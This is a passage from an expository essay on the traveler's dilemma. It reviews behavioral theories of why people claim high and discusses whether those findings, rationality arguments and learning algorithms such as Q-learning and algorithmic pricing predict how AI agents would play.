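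The formula depends on differences in expected payoff, and in the traveler's dilemma those differences can be tiny. Here are the average payoffs of several claims against an opponent who is equally likely to pick any whole number from 2 to 100.

| Lucy's claim | Expected payoff, R = 2 | Expected payoff, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.98 | $21.80 |
| 60 | $42.35 | $39.08 |
| 97 | $49.08 | $32.35 |
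| 100 | $49.02 | $31.20 |

If the other traveler claims at random and the bonus is 2, claiming 100 earns Lucy on average only six cents less than the best claim, while claiming 2 earns her about $45 less. Someone who makes errors more often when they cost less will therefore often claim too much and almost never claim the equilibrium amount. When the bonus is 20, claiming 100 costs her $7.88. In general, claiming the maximum, H, costs R(2R − 1)/(H − L + 1) compared with the best claim, where R is the bonus and L is the minimum claim, as long as H − 2R is at least L. This cost grows roughly with the square of the bonus.

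These examples use payoffs in cents and a λ of 0.12, a value economists estimated from the 1999 experiment. Against random play with a bonus of 2, Lucy is over 200 times as likely to claim 97 as 2, but less than 1 percent more likely to claim 97 than 100. With a bonus of 20, she is about 2.6 times as likely to claim 60 as 100.

These calculations cover only one round of responses. In equilibrium, Pete also makes errors, and Lucy takes them into account. If his claims are scattered, she has reason to claim more, and her higher claims give him reason to do the same. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, emphasize that this feedback can move average behavior far from the Nash equilibrium, rather than just scattering choices around it. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler’s Dilemma* makes a similar point about noisy learning.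 If people's claims vary enough, players do better by comparing claims across the whole range than by undercutting one step at a time.

The next table compares the average claims in the last three rounds of the 1999 experiment with two predictions. The level-1 column is H − 2R, or the minimum claim of 80 if H − 2R is lower. The last column is the average claim in the logit equilibrium when λ is 0.12.

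| Bonus R (cents) | Average claim | Level-1 claim | Logit equilibrium average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 190 | 183 |
| 10 | 186 | 180 | 174 |
| 20 | 119 | 160 | 149 |
| 25 | 138 | 150 | 133 |
| 50 | 85 | 100 | 95 |
| 80 | 81 | 80 | 88 |

Both predictions miss by about 13 cents on average. This is weak evidence for the logit equilibrium, because its precision parameter was fitted to this experiment, while the level-1 rule has no parameter to fit. We therefore can't use the averages to choose between the level-1 rule, which assumes people choose perfectly given wrong beliefs, and the logit equilibrium, which assumes their beliefs are correct but their choices are imperfect.

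Goeree and colleagues describe a better test, an experiment in which two sellers choose prices from 60 to 160 cents and the lower-priced one sells more. As in the traveler's dilemma, each wants to undercut the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the lowest price. Prices averaged about 68 cents when the higher-priced seller sold a fifth as much as the other, and 121 when it sold four-fifths as much. The logit equilibrium, using the precision from the traveler's dilemma, predicted 78 and 128. Level-1 players would charge 90 and 133, which was close to first-round prices, but prices in the one-fifth version then fell well below 90. Goeree and colleagues conclude that level-k reasoning is better suited to games that people play only once.

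### What noise cannot explain

Random error does not easily explain the most common claim in one-shot play. Half of Goeree and Holt's students claimed exactly 300 when the bonus was 5, although 299 weakly dominates it. In a quantal response equilibrium, every claim has some chance of occurring, so 299 has a higher expected payoff than 300 and should be chosen more often.

A defender could save the theory by supposing that people make especially large errors in favor of 300. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the errors can take any form, the theory can fit any behavior in any game. Goeree and colleagues rightly reply that researchers almost always assume that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action, and that this assumption rules out a great deal. In this case, it rules out what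 half of the students did.

The averages also suggest that, when the bonus is small, something besides this kind of error draws people to the maximum claim. In the 1999 game with a 5-cent bonus, people claimed 195 on average, while no value of λ gives an average above about 188.

Some errors may also come from misunderstanding the game. The first chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* reports a one-shot task in which people decided alone. They had no opponent to think about, so it was easy to identify when they failed to maximize money. Such failures were common with plain, fairly standard instructions. Improving the instructions, or reinforcing them in any of several ways, removed about half of the failures. Researchers should therefore allow for people who didn't grasp the payoffs before using an elaborate theory to explain high claims in a one-shot experiment.

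### Why practice may not remove errors

In the 1999 experiment, claims with the smallest bonuses rose and stayed high as people played. If errors come from inexperience, they should have shrunk instead. McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate their payoffs more precisely with practice, and perfect precision would bring claims down to the minimum.

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, suggests why players' precision might stop improving. His players start by choosing at random. He gradually raises their precision and, at each stage, lets them respond repeatedly to the latest pattern of claims. As long as the pattern settles, they can learn from it and become more precise. Above some level of precision, the pattern no longer settles, because players undercut each other until claims are low. A higher claim then loses little and may earn much more if the other player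 also claims high, so claims jump back up. Payoffs now change too much from round to round for players to estimate them better.

In the traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200, this limit is a precision of 0.31 when the bonus is 10 and 0.12 when it is 25. The resulting average claims broadly agree with the 1999 data when the bonus is small but are too high when it is large. But Compte found that with bonuses above 40, adding a small random slip between the claim a player intends and the one she makes can remove the obstacle, and intended claims then fall to 80. Slips of the same size change little when the bonus is smaller.

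This explanation is attractive because it doesn't need a separately fitted precision parameter and explains why practice has opposite effects at large and small bonuses. But it concerns experienced players and doesn't explain why people who play only once also claim near the maximum.

### Minimizing regret

Halpern and Pass dropped the assumption that Lucy has definite beliefs about Pete. Instead, she wants a claim that she won't regret much, whatever Pete claims. Her regret is the most she could have earned against his claim, minus what she actually earned.

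In the original game, the bonus is 2. If Pete claims y, and y is above 2, the most Lucy could earn is y + 1, by undercutting him by a dollar. Her regret is the difference between that and what she earns. If she claims more than he does, she gets y − 2, so her regret is 3. If she matches him, her regret is 1. If she claims a lower number x, she gets x + 2, so her regret is y − x − 1, which reaches its maximum of 99 − x when Pete claims 100.

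The worst regret is therefore $97 from claiming 2 and $49 from claiming 50. It is lowest, at $3, for every claim from 96 to 100, so Lucy keeps those claims and deletes the rest.

In the second round, she assumes Pete has done the same. The table shows her regret for each remaining pair of claims, now comparing only the claims she has kept.

| Lucy's claim | Pete claims 96 | Pete claims 97 | Pete claims 98 | Pete claims 99 | Pete claims 100 | Worst regret |
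|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 has a worst-case regret of 2, so both players claim 97. In the contest among members of the Game Theory Society, 97 was also the most profitable claim, averaging $85.09 against the other submitted strategies.

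For a bonus of R, the first round keeps the claims from 100 − 2R to 100, and the second keeps only 100 − 2R + 1. With a bonus of 20, this is 61, and with a bonus of 50 or more, only 2 remains. These are almost exactly the level-1 claims, even though Halpern and Pass use no probabilities, so changing the bonus can't distinguish between the two theories. A better experiment would keep the same set of possible opposing claims and change only how often each occurs. A level-1 player who knew those frequencies would respond to them, while a player minimizing regret under the basic version of the theory would not.

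The obvious objection is that if Lucy knows Pete will claim 97, she should claim 96. Halpern and Pass accept this. Their players give overwhelming weight to the possibility that the other player might do anything, very little to the possibility that he minimizes regret, and far less to the possibility that he expects others to minimize it. Common knowledge of rationality instead assumes that players are certain of every layer of reasoning. Halpern and Pass's account seems more plausible for two strangers playing once, but it has Lucy assume almost nothing about what Pete will do, even when she has good evidence about how people play.

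The first round may be more realistic than the second. It allows every claim from 96 to 100, including 100, which is hard to explain as the favored claim under quantal response equilibrium or level-1 reasoning. In Goeree and Holt's game with a bonus of 5, it allows every claim from 290 to 300, and at least 74 percent of the students made claims in that range. It doesn't explain why so many of them chose exactly 300, but a round number would be a natural choice among claims that seem equally good.

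### Good enough, and usefully wrong

*Satisficing Equilibrium* keeps the idea of equilibrium but lets each player choose any of her k best responses to what the other is doing. When k is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. When k is 2 and the bonus is 2, every pair of matching claims is an equilibrium, because matching is a second-best response to any claim above the minimum.

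The size of the bonus matters here too, because it changes how matching ranks among a player's responses. If Pete claims 100 and the bonus is 20, Lucy earns more by claiming anything from 81 to 99 than by matching him, so matching is only her twentieth-best response. Players who will accept any of their top four responses could both claim 100 when the bonus is 2, but not when it is 20. However, the ranking also depends on which claims are allowed. If players could claim in half-dollars, matching would drop to about fortieth, although the money at stake would be the same.

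The theory also allows too many equilibria. With a bonus of 2, both players claiming 3 is an equilibrium, and so is both claiming 100. *Satisficing Equilibrium* acknowledges that predicting high claims requires a further theory of which equilibrium people select. The paper proposes a separate game, with requests from 1 to 10, that would distinguish its theory from level-k reasoning. Its theory predicts requests between 8 and 10 if players accept any of their four (or fewer) best responses, while level-k reasoning predicts requests of 5 or less from players who reason for two or more steps.

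Heller and Winter (*Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, 2020) suggest that people may hold false beliefs because the beliefs are profitable. In their example, the bonus is 2 and both players claim 99, but each thinks the other is equally likely to claim 99 or 100. Given that belief, claiming 99 has an expected payoff of 100, the same as claiming 98, so neither has a reason to switch. If one player gave up the false belief and switched to 98, the other would notice and stop claiming 99, and the first player would gain nothing.

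Wishful thinking can support high claims more easily when the bonus is small. For a claim of 99 to seem at least as good to Lucy as 98, she has to believe that the chance of Pete claiming 100 is at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the bonus. That minimum is 50 percent when the bonus is 2 and 95 percent when it is 20.

This explanation fits people who know each other's habits better than it fits strangers in a laboratory. Pete can't respond to Lucy's optimism if he can't detect it. Heller and Winter answer that biased beliefs may spread over time through social learning, because people imitate those who do well. People might then carry their optimism into the laboratory, but this is hard to test with the traveler's dilemma alone.

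### Caring about the other player

All of these explanations assume that players care only about their own money. A player who also cares about the other player's money may rationally claim 100, but how much she has to care depends on the bonus.

Suppose Lucy expects Pete to claim 100 and values each dollar he receives *a* times as much as a dollar of her own. If she claims 99 instead of 100, she gains R − 1 and he loses R + 1, where R is the bonus. She therefore prefers to match his claim if *a* is at least (R − 1)/(R + 1). This threshold is one-third when the bonus is 2 and about 0.9 when it is 20, so with the larger bonus she has to care about a stranger's money almost as much as her own.

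Lucy would match a claim of 300 in Goeree and Holt's game with the 5-cent bonus only if she valued Pete's money at least two-thirds as much as her own. This sounds like a lot for a stranger, but she gives up only 4 cents by matching, and people may be more generous with 4 cents than with $40.

Other motives, such as a dislike of being ahead, have different thresholds. If Lucy has this dislike, she may object to the gap of 2R that undercutting creates. She will match if each dollar of lead bothers her at least as much as losing (R − 1)/(2R) dollars. This threshold is 0.25 when the bonus is 2 and stays below 0.5 however large the bonus gets, so it rises much more slowly than the one for kindness. A strong enough dislike of being ahead could therefore support high claims at any bonus, if she expects the other player to claim high too.

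*A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* bases its predictions on the appeal of cooperating, the temptation to defect, and the risk that the other player will defect. For Goeree and Holt's one-shot game, it predicts a mixture of 296 and 297 when the bonus is 5 and the minimum claim when the bonus is 180. Both predictions are close to the average claims, but the model again fails to predict the large group of people who claim exactly 300.

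The experiment by Becchetti and colleagues, which gave the two players separate bonuses, provides some evidence against kindness as the main cause of high claims. Raising only Pete's bonus and penalty makes being undercut worse for him, so a kind Lucy should become less willing to undercut him. Yet people did not claim more when only the other player's bonus rose, and sometimes they claimed less. Fear that the other player would claim less seems to have outweighed any extra concern for him. This doesn't rule out kindness, because concern raises claims while fear lowers them, and the experiment measures only the combined effect.

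### Four sources of departure

These theories explain the departure from equilibrium in four ways: limited calculation, noise, beliefs about the other player, and preferences about more than one's own payoff. Only limited calculation and noise conflict with the rational-agent model, which allows for mistaken beliefs and unselfish preferences.

| Source | Theories that rely on it | How an experimenter could isolate it |
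|---|---|---|
| Limited calculation | Satisficing equilibrium | Show players the expected payoff of every claim |
| Noise | Quantal response equilibrium, barriers to learning | Give the same person the same choice several times |
| Beliefs about the other player | Level-k, cognitive hierarchy, biased-belief equilibrium | Tell players exactly how often the opponent makes each claim |
| Preferences other than one's own payoff | Kindness, dislike of being ahead | Compare play against a person with play against a computer that makes the same claims |

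The sources overlap. For example, people may hold level-1 beliefs because a better forecast is too hard to work out, and in that case limited calculation is the deeper cause. Regret minimization doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows because it is a rule for choosing without definite beliefs.

Multiplying every payoff by ten would also help distinguish these explanations. Under the logit formula with a fixed λ, this has the same effect as making players ten times as precise. It changes nothing for level-k players, people minimizing regret, or people with the social preferences described above. Rubinstein's unpaid respondents and Goeree and Holt's paid students made similar claims, which is hard to reconcile with a precision tied to real money. Compte's limit on learning avoids this problem because multiplying all the payoffs doesn't change the claims he predicts.

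Asking people what they expect can separate beliefs from the other sources of high claims, but it won't show where the beliefs came from. Heller and Winter propose asking players to predict both their own opponent's choice and the choice of someone in the same position in another pair. If people hold optimistic beliefs because those beliefs help them strategically, they should predict the person in the other pair more accurately than their own opponent. If they can't reason any further, the two predictions should be equally wrong.

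## Why might the human results say something about AI agents?

All of these theories are about people. Whether they apply to machines depends partly on whether machines will be rational in the economists' sense, a goal many AI researchers have adopted. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes the field as an effort to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The paper calls this synthetic agent *machina economicus*.

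Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made the stronger claim that sufficiently advanced systems will push themselves toward economic rationality, whatever their design, unless someone deliberately counteracts the tendency. He reasoned that a system with a goal gains by improving its own software, because the improvement helps with everything it does afterward. To avoid changing its goal by accident, it will write the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It will then try to maximize the expected value of that number.

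Agents have a reason to maximize because inconsistent agents lose resources and get nothing in return. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Other people can also profit from such inconsistencies by offering a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine that can rewrite itself would look for all its possible weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and remove them if that didn't take too many resources.

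Designers have their own reasons to want rational machines. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defense. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The control system has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of preventing it, and because lives are at stake, its designers will want it to do so consistently.

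### Consistency does not lead to 2

Suppose Omohundro is right, and a perfectly consistent machine that wants only money takes Lucy's place. Its consistency rules out only a claim of 100. To arrive at 2, it would also need the many layers of certainty about Pete's rationality, and the argument about exploitation supplies none of them.

A high claim isn't exploitable in Omohundro's sense either. If the machine claims $97 and Pete undercuts it with $96, he gets $98 and the machine gets $94. If it had claimed $2, it would have received $4. If it learns that Pete claims $96, it has a reason to claim $95 next time, but no reason to go straight to $2.

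AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes a more general objection, which it credits to the researcher Rohin Shah. Any behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility, because an agent could have a utility function that ranks that behavior highest. For example, a machine that values Pete's dollars as much as its own can rationally claim 100 whatever the bonus is, because raising its claim never reduces the total payout.

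We therefore can't predict much from an agent's consistency until we know what it wants. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give us reason to expect pressure toward goal-directed behavior, meaning behavior that consistently makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Even if Grace is right, a machine whose goal is money still has to guess what Pete, the other traveler, will claim.

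*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the link between exploitation and expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be modeled as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but their theorem contains nothing about exploitation. One condition, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone with incomplete preferences might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, with or without a dollar added to the egg. They could then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

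The person can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. If they know which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never makes them act against their preferences. They can't be exploited this way, yet no utility function describes them. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the supposed theorem more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

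This objection matters less in the traveler's dilemma than elsewhere, because all the payoffs are in dollars and an AI agent whose goal is to make money can rank any two amounts. It could matter for an agent that has to weigh its owner's profit against fairness to a stranger.

### What a limited machine can do

Omohundro accepts that no machine has enough computing power for full rationality. If a system has S possible observations and A possible actions at each of N steps, finding the best action by straightforward search takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computations. Ten observations, ten actions and ten steps would require about 10^21. So he expects systems to approximate rationality as well as their resources allow, moving from simple reflexes through learning and deliberation toward full rationality as computing power grows. *AI prediction case study 5* agrees that bounded rationality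 is the best that real agents can achieve, but adds that being exploitable doesn't by itself imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the same limit but propose a different ideal. Choosing an action takes computing time, so perfectly rational agents can exist only in trivial environments. It isn't enough for a program to find the right answer eventually, because a chess program that does so might take 10^50 times too long to move. Having the program first work out which calculations are worth doing doesn't solve the problem, since that can be harder than choosing the move.

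Russell and Subramanian instead ask which program a designer should install. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its hardware could run. They judge a program by its overall performance, so a bounded-optimal program may contain shortcuts that give poor answers in some situations.

Limits can even change which outcomes are equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, unlimited players defect in every round in any equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If the number of internal states in each machine is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Neyman's result doesn't carry over directly to a single round of the traveler's dilemma, where there is no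 history to remember, but it shows that two limited players can do better than two unlimited ones.

In the traveler's dilemma, the best program depends on the likely opponent. A program that always claimed 97 would have scored higher than one that always claimed 2 in the Game Theory Society contest, but the program claiming 2 would do better against opponents who always claim 2. So neither bounded optimality nor rationality determines what to claim without an assumption about the opponents.

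An essay published by Edge argues that if no real agent can attain classical rationality, some supposed human failings may appear only because researchers have compared people with the wrong ideal. That is a reason to look at how people play for hints about other limited agents.

### The argument from human evidence

Put as simply as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. People are capable agents.
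2. They depart from equilibrium in predictable ways.
3. Some of the causes would affect any bounded agent, or any agent trained on human behavior.
4. So equilibrium should not be the default forecast for AI.

Clifton (2020), in the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The agenda concerns AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton writes that such systems or their operators "will not necessarily be well-modeled as rational agents", because some will have people involved in their decisions, and others may come out of evolutionary training with a complicated set of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. Clifton also asks whether training AI agents together will give them humanlike bargaining habits, such as giving up some of their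 own payoff to punish unfairness, and how that would affect whether classical or behavioral game theory predicts them better. Clifton leaves this question open, so the agenda does not make the full argument above.

People are clearly capable agents, and the game theorists' contest shows that high claims don't come only from ignorant people. People also depart from equilibrium in fairly predictable ways that depend on the size of the bonus. When the bonus is large, even someone who no longer assumes equilibrium by default should still expect play close to it.

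The argument depends most on whether the causes of the human results also apply to AI agents. Of the four causes, uncertainty about the other player seems the most likely to apply to every agent. It affects even an agent with unlimited computing power, unless that agent can inspect its opponent. Clifton points out that AI agents may have partial access to one another's internal workings, which people never had as they evolved. Other causes seem more specific to people. A machine needn't get bored, and if it misreads the instructions, it may do so in ways that people don't.

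Training on human behavior could carry over habits that have nothing to do with computing limits. This depends on the training method, and two methods that Clifton lists would have different effects. In imitation, a system copies what people do. In preference inference, it works out what people seem to want and pursues that. In the experiment, some students claimed exactly 300 when the bonus was 5. An imitator would also claim 300 about half the time. A system inferring preferences would first have to decide why the students chose 300. If it concluded that they were being kind, it might claim 300 too. If it concluded that they were careless and expected the other player to claim 300, it would claim 299 to earn an extra 4 cents.

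Even if all the premises hold, the human results show only that capable agents don't always play the equilibrium. People are a single species with similar brains, so we can't infer from them how most capable agents play. A machine could play differently from people and still not play the equilibrium.

### Three rival predictions

The possible causes of high claims lead to different forecasts for machines.

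If people claim high because they can't or don't carry the reasoning far enough, stronger systems should move toward equilibrium. Omohundro's account of growing computing power would suggest the same for any departure from equilibrium caused by a lack of computing power. But the movement could be slow. With a bonus of 2, reasoning ten steps instead of one would lower a level-k player's claim only from 97 to 88, while with a bonus of 50, one step would lower it to 2. Testers who use only a small bonus could therefore miss a large improvement in reasoning.

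If people make high claims because of what they believe the other player will do, an AI agent's claim should also depend on its opponent. If the agent thinks Pete may well claim 100, it should make a high claim, but if it learns that Pete is a program that always claims 2, it should claim 2 as well. A more capable agent would predict its opponent's claim better and respond better to that prediction. It could therefore claim more than a weaker agent against people, and less against an opponent that follows the equilibrium argument.

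People's beliefs about machines complicate this. Clifton notes that people in experiments tend to assume others reason less deeply than they do, but may not assume this about a computer they consider highly intelligent. If Lucy thinks a machine will follow the argument all the way to 2, she will claim less than she would against Pete. A machine that anticipates this should claim less too. Both would then earn less than two ordinary students would, although neither made a mistake.

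If AI agents play like people because they imitate human text, they should reproduce the claims people make and how those claims change with the bonus. They should also reproduce the wide spread of claims, the large group at exactly the maximum, and oddities such as ignoring the other player's bonus when one's own is high, as people did in Becchetti and colleagues' experiment. Stronger systems would presumably imitate people better, so their play would be closer to human play, even where people are far from equilibrium.

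However, what people write about the traveler's dilemma differs from how they play it. A textbook may give the whole argument for claiming 2 without reporting what anyone actually claimed. A model could repeat that answer, much as some of Rubinstein's respondents may have remembered 180 from a course. To rule this out, an experimenter can change the story and the numbers so that the game is hard to recognize.

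| Cause of high claims | Effect of a stronger system | Effect of a different opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited calculation | Claims move toward the equilibrium | Little change |
| Beliefs about the opponent | Claims move toward the best response, which may be high | Claims follow the opponent's expected play |
| Imitation of people | Claims move toward the human pattern | Claims change as people's would |

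The table leaves out the bonus because raising it should generally lower claims under all three explanations. Varying the bonus is more useful for identifying agents that fit none of them. An agent that claims 2 at every bonus above 1 may be following the equilibrium argument or repeating it from memory. One that claims 100 at every bonus may have learned in training to value the other player's payoff as much as its own.

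### Judging a single claim

A claim of 97 is the best choice for an AI agent that is trying to maximize its payout and expects the other player to claim 98. A claim of 2 could come from perfect reasoning about a perfectly rational opponent, but a script that ignores the payoff rules and prints the lowest number allowed would also claim 2.

To judge a player's competence, we also need to know at least what it expected the other player to claim and what that player was actually likely to claim. If a machine claims 97 because it expects 98, and its opponent turns out to be a program that always claims 2, its forecast was wrong but its claim was the best response to that forecast. If it correctly expects a claim of 100 and still claims 2, it gives up $97, which is a mistake only if its sole goal is to make money.

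## What do algorithms that learn from their payoffs do?

A program can settle on a claim without reasoning about the game, by trying different claims, tracking what each one pays, and repeating those that pay well. This is reinforcement learning, and Q-learning is one of its simplest kinds.

Suppose a Q-learning program takes Lucy's place in a small traveler's dilemma, with claims from 2 to 6 and a bonus of 2. These are its payoffs, which the program isn't given in advance.

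| Program's claim | Pete claims 2 | Pete claims 3 | Pete claims 4 | Pete claims 5 | Pete claims 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The program keeps an estimate of each claim's payoff, starting at 0. After each round, it moves the estimate for the claim it just made halfway toward the payoff it received. It usually makes the claim with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random.

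At first, Pete always claims 6. The program tries each claim once, which brings its estimates for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 3. Its estimate for 5 is now the highest, so it claims 5 again. Every further round at 5 pays 7, so that estimate climbs to 5.25, then 6.125, and eventually almost to 7. The program has found the best response to 6 without any representation of another player.

Then Pete switches to 4. The program goes on claiming 5 and receives 2 each time, so its estimate for 5 falls from 7 to 4.5, 3.25 and then 2.625, which is below its estimates for 4 and 6, both still 3. If it breaks ties in favor of the lower number, it switches to 4, receives 4 and keeps claiming 4. A claim of 3 would pay 5, but the program's estimate for 3 is still 2.5, left over from one early try. It would have to pick 3 at random twice before that estimate rose above its estimate for 4. If Pete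 were a similar program and both had stopped experimenting, they could go on claiming 4 forever.

So the result depends on how much a learner experiments, whether it remembers earlier rounds, and whether its opponent is also changing. This program treats every round as a new one-shot game. A program that remembers the previous round can keep separate estimates for each outcome of that round, and may learn to answer a low claim with a low claim.

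An opponent who understands how the program learns can use this to raise both players' payoffs. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated what a player should do in the original game if the other player will best-respond to whatever mixture of claims she commits to. She should claim 97, 99 and 100 a third of the time each. A claim of 99 is then a best response, and both players average $98.33. Claims of 97 and 98 would pay the other player equally well, so in practice she should claim 100 slightly more often than 97 or 99. A learner that experiments enough will then settle on 99.

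### Learning without regret

Some learning algorithms guarantee vanishing regret. Halpern and Pass's players worried about the worst that could happen, but regret here is measured after many rounds of play. Lucy's average regret is how much more she would have earned per round by making the best fixed claim every time, against the same claims by Pete. An algorithm has vanishing regret if this average shrinks to zero or below as the game goes on, whatever Pete does.

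If both players use such algorithms, the overall pattern of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Let z(i, j) be the share of rounds in which Lucy claims i and Pete claims j, and let π(i, j) be Lucy's payoff in those rounds. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every fixed claim k,

Σ z(i, j) π(i, j) ≥ Σ z(i, j) π(k, j),

and the same is true for Pete. The left side is what Lucy earned on average, and the right side is what she would have earned by always claiming k. The inequality therefore just means that she has no regret, which is why vanishing regret leads there.

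Players can earn far more in these equilibria than at (2, 2). In an example from Leonardos and Melolidakis, both players claim 100 in half of the rounds and both claim 98 in the other half, so each earns 99 on average. If Lucy had always claimed 99, she would have earned 101 in half of the rounds and 96 in the rest, or 98.5 on average. Always claiming 98 or 97 would have earned her 99, and no other fixed claim would have earned her more. But both players claiming 100 every time is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because Lucy could have earned 101 by always claiming 99.

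A larger bonus makes such patterns less profitable but doesn't rule them out. With a bonus of 20, both players can claim 100 in half of the rounds and 62 in the other half, earning an average of 81 each. If one player switched to the best fixed claim, 61, while the other kept to the pattern, that player would also earn 81.

Vanishing regret allows high claims but doesn't guarantee them, since (2, 2) also satisfies the inequality. A slightly stricter condition rules out high claims. Suppose Lucy looks only at the rounds in which she claimed 100 and asks whether another claim would have earned more. In the 100-and-98 pattern, the answer is yes, because 99 would have. If both players' algorithms also eliminate this more specific kind of regret, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In the traveler's dilemma, (2, 2) is the only one, so these algorithms can end up earning much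 less than algorithms that meet only the weaker condition. Play also approaches (2, 2) when both players always best-respond to the overall frequencies of each other's past claims.

### Small steps down, large jumps up

*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* explains why it matters how far a learner searches from its current claim. If players have only two claims to choose from, and these differ by less than the bonus, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the lower claim always earns more. If the two claims differ by more than the bonus, each player does best by matching the other. For example, against a claim of $100, claiming $100 earns $100 and claiming $2 earns $4.

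The paper first tests this idea in a model of natural selection, in which claims that earn more than average become more common in a very large population. Without mutation, the highest claims die out one after another until everyone claims the minimum, whatever the bonus. Random mutation can prevent this when the bonus is small. With a bonus of 2 and a mutation rate of 70 percent, the most common claim is 96. This extremely high rate makes most opponents close to random, so the result is much like level-1 reasoning, in which 96 and 97 are the best replies to a random opponent.

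In another of the paper's models, 100 players reproduce for 1,000 generations, and each mutation can move a claim only a limited distance. Populations reach high claims when mutations are frequent and large. Otherwise, claims tend to fall gradually, especially if small differences in earnings strongly affect who reproduces.

A model with only two players comes closer to a learning program. From time to time, a player picks an alternative claim at random and works out what it would have earned against the other player's current claim. She switches to it with probability

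1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain)),

where β measures how much payoffs influence her. When β is 1 and the bonus is 2, the players' claims keep changing but stay in the upper part of the range.

The formula shows how they get there. If both players claim 2, any higher claim would cost Lucy $2, but she still switches to one about 12 percent of the time. Once she moves to 80, for example, every other claim would pay Pete more than 2 does, so he soon moves up as well. They would have to undercut each other by small amounts to go back down, but a random draw from 99 possible claims rarely lands just below the other player's. If Pete does undercut Lucy, she earns the same from any claim above his, so she loses nothing by moving up again.

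With a bonus of 20, moving up from (2, 2) would cost Lucy $20, and she accepts a given higher claim with a probability of about two in a billion. The rule therefore reproduces the effect of the bonus on human claims. The same rule leads players to defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where there are no distant options worth moving to.

Who plays whom can matter too. *Evolution of cooperation in spatial traveler's dilemma game* (Li, Yu and Lin, 2012) placed players on a square grid, where they played against their neighbors and copied their neighbors' strategies, and this also helped high claims survive.

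Researchers have published little about reinforcement learning in the traveler's dilemma itself. Compte's model, in which noisy players gradually become more precise, comes close. But those players know the expected payoff of every claim, apart from some noise, while a Q-learner has to discover payoffs one claim at a time.

### Sellers who undercut each other

Economists have studied Q-learning much more thoroughly in markets, where sellers face a similar problem. Basu noticed the resemblance in 1994. If two shops sell the same product, the cheaper one wins the customers, so they may undercut each other until neither makes any profit.

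The resemblance isn't perfect. If Pete claims a dollar more than Lucy and the bonus is small, he still receives almost as much as she does, but a shop that charges more than its rival may sell nothing. Shops also compete day after day and can see each other's past prices, so they can respond to a price cut.

The best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had two Q-learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The firms' products differed somewhat, so the more expensive firm kept some of its customers. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of the market played once) to just above the monopoly price (which maximizes the firms' combined profit).

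Each program remembered both prices from the previous period. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and for each pair the program kept 15 estimates, one for each price it could charge next. That made 3,375 estimates in all. It updated them with the rule

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the price the program has just charged, and s′ is the pair of prices that results. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the program's highest estimate for the next period. The learning rate α determines how quickly estimates change, and δ determines how much future profits count. The program in the small traveler's dilemma used the same rule with α = 1/2, δ = 0 and no memory.

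The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Pairs of Q-learners aren't guaranteed in theory to settle down, but nearly all of them did.

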